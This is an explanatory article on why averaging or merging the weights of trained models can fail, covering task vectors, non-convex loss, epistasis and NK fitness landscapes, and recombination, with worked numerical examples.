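# Why averaging or merging trained models sometimes fails, and what that implies for oversight

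## What it means to average, merge or ensemble trained models

Model merging techniques turn several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their learned weights, with no further training. Developers use them to combine skills that copies of a model learned in separate training runs. The merged model sometimes outperforms every original and sometimes produces nothing usable. An ensemble, an older technique, leaves the original networks unchanged and combines only their answers.

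### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function that turns an input (a photograph, a stretch of text) into an output (a label, a guess at the next word) through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists the open language models commonly used for merging, which have between half a billion and 405 billion weights. Listed in a fixed order, a model's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight, which researchers call weight space. Two models of the same design are two points in this space, so we can measure the distance between them or find the point halfway.

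A training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Since every setting of the weights has a loss, the loss forms a landscape over weight space, and training moves the point that represents the network downhill.

Few developers train a model from scratch. Most take a base model, which a company or laboratory has already trained at great expense on broad data, and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a narrower task or behaviour. Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta with about seven billion weights, is the base for both Meta's own chat version and Meditron-7B, which a different group trained further on medical texts.

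Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, one by one, leaves a list of changes: which weights the fine-tuning raised, which it lowered, and by how much. This list is the task vector. With θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, it is

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀,

and adding it back to θ₀ recovers the fine-tuned model exactly.

### Three ways of combining models

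The simplest combination is weight averaging. Given N models with weights θ₁ to θ_N, the averaged model has the weights

θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N.

If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, it is 0.4 in the average. The models must have the same architecture, since otherwise there is no way to tell which weights to average together. In *Model Merging*, a tutorial for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone trace the idea to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, who averaged successive states of a single training run. In 1996, Utans proposed averaging the weights of several networks to approximate an ensemble with less computation. The best-known recent form is the model soup, an average of several fine-tunes of one base model for one task.

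Merging, in the narrower sense of the word, combines models trained for different tasks or behaviours. The usual recipe adds their task vectors to the base model, each multiplied by a coefficient λ that sets how much of it goes in:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Nτ_N.

This operation overlaps with averaging. With two models and both coefficients at one half, the formula gives θ₀ + ½(θ₁ − θ₀) + ½(θ₂ − θ₀). The base model cancels, leaving the plain average, ½(θ₁ + θ₂). Raffel and colleagues therefore call the two operations "in a sense" equivalent. The coefficients can also take other values. Setting both to 1 applies each set of changes at full strength and gives a model twice as far from the base model as the average is. A coefficient can also be negative. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), describes how subtracting the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic text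 from the base model makes the base model less toxic.

More elaborate methods, such as TIES and DARE, first discard part of each task vector so that fewer changes conflict. The right coefficient, λ, depends on the method. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models, using a λ of 1.0 for plain task vectors and 0.1 for TIES.

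An ensemble keeps every model whole, gives them all the same input, and averages their outputs or takes a vote. The models can have different architectures and bases, but their outputs must have the same form. As Raffel and colleagues point out, N models must make N predictions for every input, so time and memory grow in proportion to N, while a merged model needs no more of either than one of the models it was made from.

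(Usage is not settled. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Model Merging*, count ensembling as one branch of merging, whereas Song and Zheng present merging as the alternative to it. The distinction matters more than the label, because combining weights can fail in a way that combining outputs does not.)

### Why the midpoint of two good models can be bad

Whether averaging is safe depends on the shape of the loss. A function f is convex if, for any two points a and b, its value at the midpoint is no higher than the average of its values at the two ends:

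f((a + b)/2) ≤ (f(a) + f(b))/2.

A continuous function is convex if its value midway between any two points is at most the average of its values at those points. The function x², whose graph is shaped like a bowl, is convex. Its value is 1 at both −1 and 1, and 0 halfway between. If a neural network's loss were convex in its weights, averaging could never do much harm, because the average of two models would have at most the average of their losses. If both models had the lowest possible loss, so would their average.

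A network with two weights is enough to show that this is false. Suppose that it takes a number x, multiplies it by w₁, and multiplies the result by w₂, so that its output is w₁w₂x. Its task is to return x unchanged. Measured as the squared error at x = 1, its loss is

(w₁w₂ − 1)².

With weights (1, 1), the output is 1 · 1 · x = x and the loss is 0. The weights (−1, −1) also give a loss of 0, because the two minus signs cancel. The average of these weights is (0, 0), which makes the network return 0 for every input and gives a loss of (0 − 1)² = 1. The midpoint rule for convexity would require 1 ≤ 0, so the loss is not convex.

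Averaging the outputs of the same two models gives a loss of 0, because each model returns x and so does their average. Averaging the weights failed because the models produce the same behaviour with incompatible weights, which an average of outputs doesn't combine. Squared error is a convex function of the output, though not of the weights, so an ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average of its members' squared errors.

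For other pairs of perfect weights, the harm from averaging depends on how far apart they are. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both multiply to 1. Their midpoint, (1.5, 0.75), has a product of 1.125 and a loss of about 0.016, which is harmless for most purposes. But the midpoint of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is (5.5, 0.55), which has a product of 3.025 and a loss of about 4.1, worse than returning 0 every time. This average fails even though the signs match, because the two solutions are far apart and the curve of perfect solutions that joins them bends away from the straight line between them.

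Real networks have many more equivalent but incompatible solutions. Between its input and output, a network computes intermediate values in hidden units, whose order within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights into and out of each, moves the network to a different point in weight space but leaves its function exactly the same. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L such rearrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each, which is 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten units. Averaging a network with a reordered copy of itself produces units that each blend two units that did unrelated jobs. The copy performs as well as the original, so if the loss were convex, their average would perform at least as well too, but in general it performs far worse.

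Fine-tuning from a shared base model removes much of this trouble. All the fine-tunes inherit one ordering of the hidden units, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way. Song and Zheng state a bound that shows why the distance matters. If the curvature of the loss is nowhere greater than L (a different L from the number of layers), then

loss(θ_avg) − ½(loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)) ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

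where the last term is the squared distance between the two models. Halve the distance, and the greatest possible damage falls to a quarter. For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the squared distance is 8 and the curvature along the line between them reaches 4, so the bound allows a loss of 4 where the true figure is 1. It is loose even in two dimensions, and nobody should expect it to predict the loss of a merged language model. It does give a reason to expect that close relatives will average better than strangers. Experimenters can also check the matter directly, by measuring the loss along the straight line between two models; when it stays low all the way, the models have the property called linear mode connectivity.

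### Why people merge models

Merging is attractive mainly because it takes little computation. It requires a single pass over the weights, without the repeated passes over data that training needs. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that many people use for merging. MergeKit loads only the pieces of each model that it needs at a given moment, so it can run on a laptop with little memory and no graphics processor. The user writes a short configuration file that lists the models, the method and the coefficients.

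The basic recipe also needs no training data. This matters a lot in practice because people who publish a fine-tuned model often don't release the data. In Crisostomi's example, someone can merge a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese, without having either data set. Companies also merge models. Raffel and colleagues cite Command A, a commercial model from the company Cohere that covers 23 languages, as a successful product of merging.

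Merging takes little compute, but choosing the coefficients well means testing candidates. According to Crisostomi, methods that search for good coefficients by simulated evolution can require thousands of evaluations, each a full run over a large set of test questions.

Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people had used MergeKit for thousands of merges. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derived model, such as fine-tunes. But Crisostomi puts merges at roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models.

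In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. They also found that merged language models had on average 30% more influence, measured by the downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models with the same parent. They add that this does not show that merging caused the popularity, since people could easily be choosing promising models to merge. All these counts are shaky because fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent.

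Goddard and colleagues found that the merging method can determine whether a merged model outperforms the models it was made from. They merged the two descendants of Llama2-7B mentioned above, the chat model and the medical Meditron-7B, and tested the results on three medical and three general benchmarks. A plain linear blend of the weights beat both original models on all six. It scored 39.1 on questions from the US medical licensing exam, against 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 48.4, against 33.1 for Meditron and 46.4 for the chat model. Some of these margins are small enough to be luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for an improvement on all six benchmarks. When they merged the same two models with a combination of DARE and TIES, the result scored between the two originals on every benchmark.

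Fine-tuning can teach a model a behaviour, such as refusing to help with dangerous requests, as well as a skill. Either way, the resulting task vector is a list of weight changes. When does a mix of models keep the skills and behaviours of the originals? Can developers make a model that is both safe and capable by merging a safe model with a capable one?

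## Epistasis, the NK model and the mixing of two good designs

When two organisms that each do well have offspring, the offspring inherits some genes from each parent. Whether it keeps the strengths of both depends on how much each gene's effect changes with the other genes present. Biologists call this dependence epistasis, a word that William Bateson and his colleagues introduced in 1907. Researchers in complex systems and business strategy later applied the mathematics of epistasis to other things with interacting parts.

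### Epistasis and its kinds

Take two sites in a genome. Write a and b for the original versions, A and B for the mutated ones, and f for fitness, a measure of how fast organisms with a given set of genes multiply. If the two mutations act independently, the gain from having both equals the gain from A plus the gain from B. Epistasis is the amount by which the joint gain departs from that sum. Written out, most of the terms cancel:

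ε = f(AB) − f(Ab) − f(aB) + f(ab).

The table gives an invented example of each kind.

| Kind of epistasis | f(ab) | f(Ab) | f(aB) | f(AB) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Sign | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Reciprocal sign (harmful alone, good together) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal sign (good alone, harmful together) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

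In the magnitude row, A always helps, adding 1 to fitness on its own and 3 when B is present. In the sign row, A lowers fitness from 2 to 1 on its own but raises it from 3 to 4 when B is present, while B helps with or without A. Both rows have the same ε, so we can't tell from ε alone whether a mutation is ever harmful.

In reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation reverses whether the other helps or harms. A bacterium that makes a toxin without the pump that expels it can kill itself, and one with only the pump wastes energy, but one with both can kill its competitors. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which two improvements clash. *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape* describes such a clash between beneficial mutations that arise frequently in evolution experiments.

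(Reciprocal sign epistasis doesn't guarantee that the pair beats the original. With the values 2, 1, 1 and 1.5, each mutation still reverses the effect of the other, but the double mutant is merely an inferior alternative that is hard to leave.)

### Why several peaks require reciprocal sign epistasis

Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, as Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*. Every possible genotype is a location, genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours, and fitness is height. A peak is a genotype that is fitter than all its neighbours. Natural selection moves a population uphill one mutation at a time, and Wright worried that it would leave a species stuck on the nearest peak even if there were higher peaks elsewhere.

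*Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories* (Weinreich, Watson and Chao, 2005) described how sign epistasis limits the routes selection can take to a fitness peak. If a genotype is d mutations away from a peak and each mutation helps regardless of which others are present, selection can add them in any order, which gives d! uphill routes. Sign epistasis closes some of these routes because some mutations are harmful until another is present. Srivastava and colleagues cite a well-known measurement on five mutations in an *E. coli* antibiotic-resistance gene, where only 18 of the 5! = 120 possible orders led uphill at every step.

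A landscape with fewer routes can still have a single peak. *Reciprocal sign epistasis is a necessary condition for multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (Poelwijk, Tanase-Nicola and colleagues, 2011) proves the claim in its title. To see why it is true, suppose that a landscape has two peaks and that no two genotypes are equally fit. Among all the chains of single mutations from one peak to the other, choose the one whose lowest point is highest. Call the least fit genotype on that chain L and its neighbours on the chain X and Y, both of which are fitter than L. X and Y differ by two mutations, so they are also connected through a fourth genotype, M. If M were fitter than L, replacing L with M would give a chain with a higher lowest point, and we would have chosen that chain instead. M must therefore be less fit than L, so both of the genotypes between X and Y are less fit than X and Y, which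 is reciprocal sign epistasis.

Dawid, Kiviet and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis*, found this in a real system consisting of a protein that switches a gene off and the stretch of DNA it binds. The measured landscape had 19 peaks. Every direct path between peaks dipped, and they found reciprocal sign epistasis at the lowest point of the most favourable paths.

The theorem depends on the assumption that there are no ties. *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations* points out that a landscape can have several peaks without sign epistasis if some mutations have no effect on fitness. According to Srivastava and colleagues, though, such a landscape must still have a modified form of reciprocal sign epistasis, between groups of mutations. For landscapes without ties, Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) found in *Relation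 Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* that n peaks require at least n − 1 reciprocal sign epistatic interactions.

Reciprocal sign epistasis doesn't guarantee multiple peaks. Srivastava and colleagues describe landscapes with many sites in which almost any randomly chosen pair of sites can show reciprocal sign epistasis while the whole landscape has one peak. So we can't infer the number of peaks from a list of clashing pairs.

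### Epistasis depends on the scale of measurement

The magnitude row of the table has the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. Measured by addition, the two mutations interact, since 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. After taking logarithms, they don't:

ln 6 − ln 2 − ln 3 + ln 1 = 0.

A doubles fitness, B triples it, and together they multiply it by six, so they show no epistasis on a logarithmic scale. The row 1, 2, 3 and 4 has no epistasis on the additive scale, but on the logarithmic scale its ε is ln 4 − ln 2 − ln 3 + ln 1, or about −0.41. Østman (2013) uses the logarithmic scale in *Effects of Epistasis and Pleiotropy on Fitness Landscapes* because he expects the effects of independent mutations to multiply. Anyone reporting an amount of epistasis therefore has to state the scale.

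Rescaling can't remove sign epistasis, though. Taking logarithms, or applying any other strictly increasing function, preserves the order of the values, so it doesn't change which mutations are harmful or where the peaks are.

Biologists use this dependence on scale to explain a common pattern, global epistasis, in which the effect of a mutation depends on how fit the organism already is rather than on which mutations it carries. If each of several mutations adds 1 to an underlying trait x, such as the stability of a protein, and fitness is 1 − 2^(−x), then the first mutation raises fitness from 0 to 0.5, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.125, in whatever order they come. The mutations are additive in the trait and interact in fitness only because the curve that converts the trait into fitness flattens out.

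Global epistasis does more damage when that curve has a hump. Suppose A and B each add 1 to x as before, but fitness is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0 and x = 2. Then ab and AB have fitness 0, and Ab and aB have fitness 1. The landscape now has two peaks, although the underlying trait has no epistasis. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* shows that selection for an intermediate trait value can produce reciprocal sign epistasis in this way. The two peaks have the same trait value and fitness, but a cross between them can produce AB, which overshoots, or ab, which falls short. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes the reverse case, in which two mutations push a protein's activity away from its optimum in opposite directions. Each mutation halves fitness on its own, but they cancel out when they occur together.

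### The NK model

Two mutations give four genotypes, which fit in a table. A genome has far too many sites for its genotypes to be listed this way, so theorists study random landscapes with an adjustable amount of epistasis. The best known is the NK model of the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) analysed its most rugged case, and *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes And Its Application to Maturation of the Immune Response* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) set out the model in full.

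A genotype is a string of N sites, each of which is 0 or 1. Every site makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own state and on the states of K other sites. The fitness of the whole string is the average of the contributions:

F(x) = (1/N) · [w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N],

where wᵢ is a function of xᵢ and the K sites that influence it. These K + 1 sites can take 2^(K+1) combinations of values. For each combination, the modeller draws wᵢ at random between 0 and 1 and writes it in a table, which then stays fixed. The random draws stand in for biochemical detail that nobody knows.

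Kauffman and Weinberger give an example with N = 3 and K = 2. The genotypes 100 and 111 are both peaks, with fitnesses of 0.83 and 0.70. The two genotypes between them, 101 (0.40) and 110 (0.63), are less fit than either peak, as the theorem about reciprocal sign epistasis requires.

With K = 0, no site affects any other. Each site has a better state, and the only peak is the string with the better state at every site. A random string has the worse state at about half of its N sites, and selection can correct these in any order, in about N/2 steps.

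With K = N − 1, every site affects every other, so changing one site replaces all N contributions with fresh random numbers. The fitness of a genotype then gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours. A genotype is a peak if it is the fittest in a group of N + 1, made up of itself and its N neighbours. Each member of the group is equally likely to be the fittest, so the probability is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N genotypes, and the expected number of peaks is therefore

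2^N / (N + 1).

For N = 10 this is 1,024/11, or about 93.

The number of peaks rises steeply between the two extremes. In simulations with 16 sites, Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. At K = 15 they found 4,370, more than the 3,855 the formula gives, and couldn't explain the difference.

Some interaction between sites can raise the fitness that a search reaches, but too much lowers it. Simulated climbs on landscapes with 96 sites ended at an average fitness of 0.66 with K = 0, 0.71 with K = 2, and 0.58 when every site depended on all the others. When Østman simulated populations of 5,000 organisms with 20 sites, the fitness they attained increased until K was about 5 and then declined. The highest peak of an NK landscape gets higher as K grows, because interacting parts can fit together in ways that independent parts can't. But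 the number of low peaks on which to get stuck also grows, and eventually this outweighs the benefit of a higher top peak.

Estimates of K for real molecules vary widely. Kauffman and Weinberger chose a K of about 40 so that the model matched the six to eight mutations by which antibodies typically improve during an immune response. *How far can you go*, a review of protein landscapes, cites values below 1 for short strands of DNA or RNA that bind a target protein, and 1 to 3 for protein folding. These lower values come from fitting the model to different molecules and properties, so they don't refute the antibody estimate, but they suggest that K = 40 is not typical.

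### When recombination helps

In sexual reproduction, recombination mixes the genes of two parents. Their offspring can therefore reach points on the fitness landscape that neither parent could reach by a single mutation, and fitness at those points may be high or low.

Suppose that four sites form two blocks, sites 1 and 2 and sites 3 and 4. A block is worth 0.8 if it is 00, 0.9 if it is 11, and 0.2 otherwise. Fitness is the average of the two blocks. One parent is 0011 and the other is 1100, so each scores (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. Both are peaks, because any single mutation lowers one block to 0.2. The best genotype is 1111, at 0.9, but a population starting at 0011 and changing by single mutations would have to pass through a genotype that scores 0.55 to reach it.

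If offspring inherit each block whole, there are four equally likely results: the two parental types, 0000 at 0.8, and 1111 at 0.9. One child in four beats both parents, and the children's average is 0.85, the same as their parents' average.

Now suppose that each site comes from either parent at random. The parents differ at all four sites, so each block is equally likely to read 00, 01, 10 or 11. Its average value is

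(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9)/4 = 0.525,

and this is also the average fitness of the children. One in sixteen is still 1111. But three quarters of them have at least one broken block, and none of those scores above 0.55. The parents and the landscape are the same in both cases, and the only difference is where recombination makes its cuts.

Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so recombination is safer when interacting genes are neighbours than when they are scattered. Srivastava and colleagues report theoretical work in which recombination greatly speeds up adaptation on a rugged landscape if the landscape is modular and recombination respects the modules. Wagner and Altenberg (1996) describe a natural module, the eye of the fruit fly. When experimenters switched on the gene *eyeless* in unusual places, such as the legs and antennae, eyes grew there with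 their parts correctly arranged.

In *The Origins of Order* (1993), Kauffman wrote that recombination helps when the high peaks lie close together or when the parts are nearly independent. Closeness matters because a child differs from its parents only at sites where the parents differ from each other, so it always lies in the region between them. If good genotypes cluster, that region is likely to be good too. Kauffman and Weinberger found such clustering at K = 2, where the highest peaks were near one another and could be reached by climbing from most genotypes. They called this cluster a "Massif Central", and it disappeared quickly as K increased.

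For the second condition, it helps to know how much of an organism's fitness comes from sites acting alone. Buzas and Dinitz (2013), in *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes*, proved that any NK landscape can be rewritten as a sum of single-site effects, pair effects, triple effects and so on, and calculated the expected size of each. From their formula it follows that single-site effects make up a share of

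(K + 1)/(2^(K+1) − 1)

of the expected variation in fitness. That is all of it at K = 0, two thirds at K = 1, 43% at K = 2, 16% at K = 4 and only 1% at K = 9. A child that inherits a site inherits its single-site effect, whichever parent the other sites come from. The effects of combinations survive only if the combination does. With K = 9, there is almost nothing that a child can inherit piecemeal.

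Simulations of whole populations give mixed results. Crona (2014), in *Recombination and peak jumping*, identified a class of complex landscapes on which recombination lets populations escape from inferior peaks. This advantage doesn't exist in a system with two sites, because a cross between the peaks 00 and 11 yields only copies of the parents and the two genotypes in the valley. But *Exploring the effect of sex on an empirical fitness landscape* (2008) simulated populations on measured landscapes and found that sex generally gave no benefit, though it cited an earlier study that found an advantage for small populations on NK landscapes.

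*Multidimensional epistasis and the transitory advantage of sex* (2014) offers a partial reconciliation in which the advantage of sex depends on the stage of the climb. Once most of a population has settled on a peak, a rare mutant that has crossed the valley will almost certainly mate with an organism still on the peak. Their offspring mostly land in the valley, and selection removes them. According to Srivastava and colleagues, theory predicts that recombining populations are more likely to stall on local peaks. On a rugged landscape without helpful structure, mixing is therefore more likely to hinder than to help.

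### Hybrids and genes that mix well

Hybrids between species that evolved separately show what can happen when two successful designs mix. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Hermann Muller explained in the 1930s and 1940s why these hybrids are often sterile or sickly. Suppose an ancestral population with genotype ab splits in two. Mutation A spreads in one half and mutation B in the other, so the populations become Ab and aB. If ab has a fitness of 1, Ab and aB might both have a fitness of 1.1, with neither population having crossed a fitness valley. But A and B have never been in the same organism, so selection could not have removed a clash between them. A hybrid that carries both might have a fitness of 0.3. Biologists call such a clash a Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibility.

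For example, some platyfish carry a gene that can cause melanoma and another gene that suppresses it. When breeders cross these fish with swordtails, and then cross the offspring back to swordtails, some of the young inherit the first gene without the second and develop tumours.

If two populations differ at k sites, k(k − 1)/2 pairs of sites could clash, which is 45 pairs for ten differences and 190 for twenty. Most pairs are probably harmless, but doubling the number of differences still roughly quadruples the number of possible clashes.

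Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A Mixability Theory for the Role of Sex in Evolution*, argued that sex favours genes that do well in combination with many different other genes, a property they named mixability. Suppose that variant A₁ of one gene gives a fitness of 1.1 with variant B₁ of another gene, but only 0.4 with B₂ or B₃. Variant A₂ gives 0.9 with B₁ and 1.0 with the other two. If organisms reproduce by cloning, the pair A₁B₁ is the fittest and takes over. If they shuffle their genes freely and all the variants start out equally common, A₁ has an average fitness of (1.1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.63, while A₂ averages 0.97. A₂ therefore spreads and A₁ dies out, so the population loses its fittest pair.

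Mixability comes from a mathematical model, and it is hard to say how much of real genome evolution it explains, but it fits well with the trouble hybrids have. Genes within one interbreeding population have had to work with one another's variants for many generations, while genes from two separated populations have not.

### Copying part of a good organisation

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the same kind of interaction in companies. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), they treated two practices as complements if doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. For two yes-or-no practices, this means that

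f(AB) − f(aB) > f(Ab) − f(ab),

which rearranges to ε > 0. Complementarity is thus positive epistasis. Their example was the move from mass production to flexible manufacturing, with adaptable machines, short production runs, low inventories and frequent changes of product. A plant that buys the adaptable machines but keeps its long runs and large inventories has paid for flexibility that it doesn't use.

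A block in the recombination example can represent such a plant. A consistent mass producer (00) is worth 0.8, a consistent flexible one (11) is worth 0.9, and a plant with one practice from each system is worth 0.2. This is called non-convex synergy, in which the parts of each system work well together but a mix of the two systems is worse than either. Managers who try one change at a time will see every first step fail, and may wrongly conclude that the old system is best.

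In *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000), Jan Rivkin used the NK model to study why successful companies stay ahead of competitors who can see much of what they do. He treated a strategy as N decisions, each of which interacts with K others. Imitators who improved their own strategy one step at a time soon got stuck on low peaks. Those who tried to copy the leader's strategy did much worse if they made small errors, because one wrong decision changes its own contribution and, on average, those of K other decisions. With K = 0, an imitator who gets 90% of the decisions right gains most of the benefit, but with a high K the same imitator may gain hardly any.

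In *Complementarities and Fit* (1995), Milgrom and Roberts discussed Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment famous for paying its workers by the piece. They argued that piece rates alone would not give a competitor Lincoln's results, because the scheme depended on the company's other policies, such as its bonuses and job security.

### A rugged landscape that is easy to climb

For decades, most of what biologists believed about large rugged landscapes came from models such as NK. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured a real one in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). They edited nine neighbouring DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. With four possible letters at each position, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 variants. The team grew bacteria carrying nearly all of them in a low dose of the antibiotic and used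 DNA sequencing to see which became more common.

The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as a maximally rugged NK landscape would have, and 408 of them had lower fitness than the unmutated gene. About one pair of mutations in eight showed reciprocal sign epistasis. The researchers simulated a million climbs from random starting points, and 76.5% reached one of the 74 high peaks, though on Wright's reasoning most should have ended up on poor ones. The figure was 73.1% in more detailed simulations with competing mutants.

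The high peaks were easy to reach. Half of them could be reached by uphill steps alone from at least 69% of the variants in the landscape, while the typical low peak could be reached from just 28 variants. One position in the protein accounted for much of this accessibility. At every high peak it held one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, and 78% of the successful climbs began with a change to one of them. The landscape also showed a form of global epistasis in which improvements shrink as fitness rises.

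*The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* TetR reports a similar combination for a different bacterial protein. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2026 calculation that, on a fully random landscape, an average of about 52.8% of genotypes can climb to any given peak, for long sequences with four possible letters at each site. Kauffman and Weinberger had believed that only a small fraction could. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that NK landscapes with a small K can be harder to cross than fully random ones, despite having fewer peaks, because the same clashes block the way wherever they occur. The number of peaks is therefore a poor guide to how hard a landscape is to climb, though a population may not take an uphill path even when one exists.

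This is good evidence against Wright's worry, at least for the landscapes that biologists have measured. Papkou and colleagues caution that their landscape covers a tiny segment of one gene, and that stronger interactions elsewhere, such as at the core of an enzyme's active site, might constrain evolution more.

Even when populations can reach high peaks by mutation, mixing two organisms from different peaks may not produce a fit one. In the measured landscape, the high peaks were about as far apart as variants picked at random, rather than clustered together. Populations that started from the same variant reached about 30 different high peaks on average, depending on chance. Papkou and colleagues found that aspartate and glutamate each confer high fitness, but with different sets of amino acids at the two neighbouring positions. Two populations can therefore become equally resistant to the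 antibiotic with versions of the enzyme whose parts are not interchangeable.

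## How epistasis carries over from genes to model weights

Two fine-tunes of one base model resemble two populations with a common ancestor. Each has gathered changes that suit its own task, but the two sets of changes have never had to work together. The definition of epistasis carries over almost unchanged if we replace genes with weights, mutations with task vectors and fitness with loss. Much of the theory of peaks and valleys doesn't carry over, because a weight can take any value, whereas a gene comes in a few versions.

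### Epistasis between two task vectors

Let L(θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a fixed set of test examples, and let A and B be two task vectors. Their epistasis is

ε = L(θ₀ + A + B) − L(θ₀ + A) − L(θ₀ + B) + L(θ₀).

Anyone who has the base model and the two fine-tunes can compute ε by testing four models. Since a lower loss is better, a positive ε here means that the two changes do worse together than their separate effects would suggest.

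Moving two terms across gives

L(θ₀ + A + B) − L(θ₀ + A) = [L(θ₀ + B) − L(θ₀)] + ε.

If L is the loss on A's task, the left-hand side is the interference from B, meaning the loss that B adds on A's task in the merged model. This equals the loss that B adds on that task when applied to the base model alone, plus the epistasis. A merge can therefore fail without epistasis if B is bad for A's task.

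Over short distances, a smooth loss is close to a quadratic function. For a step x away from the base model,

L(θ₀ + x) = L(θ₀) + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx,

where g lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and H is the curvature matrix. The entry of H in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j increases. (The expression xᵀHx is shorthand for the sum of xᵢHᵢⱼxⱼ over all pairs of weights.) When we put this into the definition of ε, the constant terms cancel, since two have a plus sign and two a minus. The slopes cancel too, because gᵀ(A + B) = gᵀA + gᵀB. That leaves

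ε = ½(A + B)ᵀH(A + B) − ½AᵀHA − ½BᵀHB = AᵀHB.

Suppose that a model has two weights and the curvature matrix H = [[2, 1.5], [1.5, 2]]. Let A raise the first weight by 1 and B raise the second by 1. With A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the product AᵀHB picks out the off-diagonal entry, so ε = 1.5. To see this in actual losses, give the base model a loss of 3 and a slope of −2 along each weight:

L(θ₀ + x) = 3 − 2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₁² + x₂² + 1.5x₁x₂.

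| Model | Step x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0) | 3 |
| A only | (1, 0) | 2 |
| B only | (0, 1) | 2 |
| A and B at full strength | (1, 1) | 2.5 |
| A and B at half strength | (½, ½) | 1.875 |

Changes A and B each lower the loss from 3 to 2 on their own. Without epistasis, the two together would lower it to 1, but they lower it only to 2.5. Each change therefore makes the model worse when the other is already in place, which is called reciprocal sign epistasis.

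If these were genes, the first four rows would be the whole landscape, and a population at A or at B would be stuck on its peak. But this loss is a bowl with a single lowest point, near (0.57, 0.57). The last row is close to that point and beats both parents. So reciprocal sign epistasis between two task vectors may only show that their sum overshoots the lowest point, and doesn't show that a barrier separates the two models.

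With more than two task vectors, there are also interactions among triples, quadruples and so on. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) gives the number of epistatic interactions as 2ⁿ − (n + 1) for n changes that are each present or absent. For eight task vectors that is 247, of which 28 involve pairs. A quadratic loss has only the pairwise interactions, so a developer who had measured every pair could predict the loss of any combination. On a real loss, the other 219 can matter too.

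### The midpoint rule

The same quadratic formula shows what averaging does. Let the parents have weights θ₁ and θ₂, let m be their midpoint, and let d = θ₁ − θ₂. The parents then lie at m + ½d and m − ½d, and their losses are

L(m ± ½d) = L(m) ± ½gᵀd + ⅛dᵀHd,

with the slope g taken at m. Averaging the two removes the slope term, so

(average loss of the parents) − L(m) = ⅛dᵀHd.

In the example, A and B differ by d = (1, −1), and dᵀHd = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. The midpoint's loss should therefore be one eighth lower than the parents' average of 2, and it is. Averaging helps when the loss curves upward between two models, and it helps more the further apart they are. If the loss curves downward, the midpoint is worse than the parents' average, so there is a barrier between the models.

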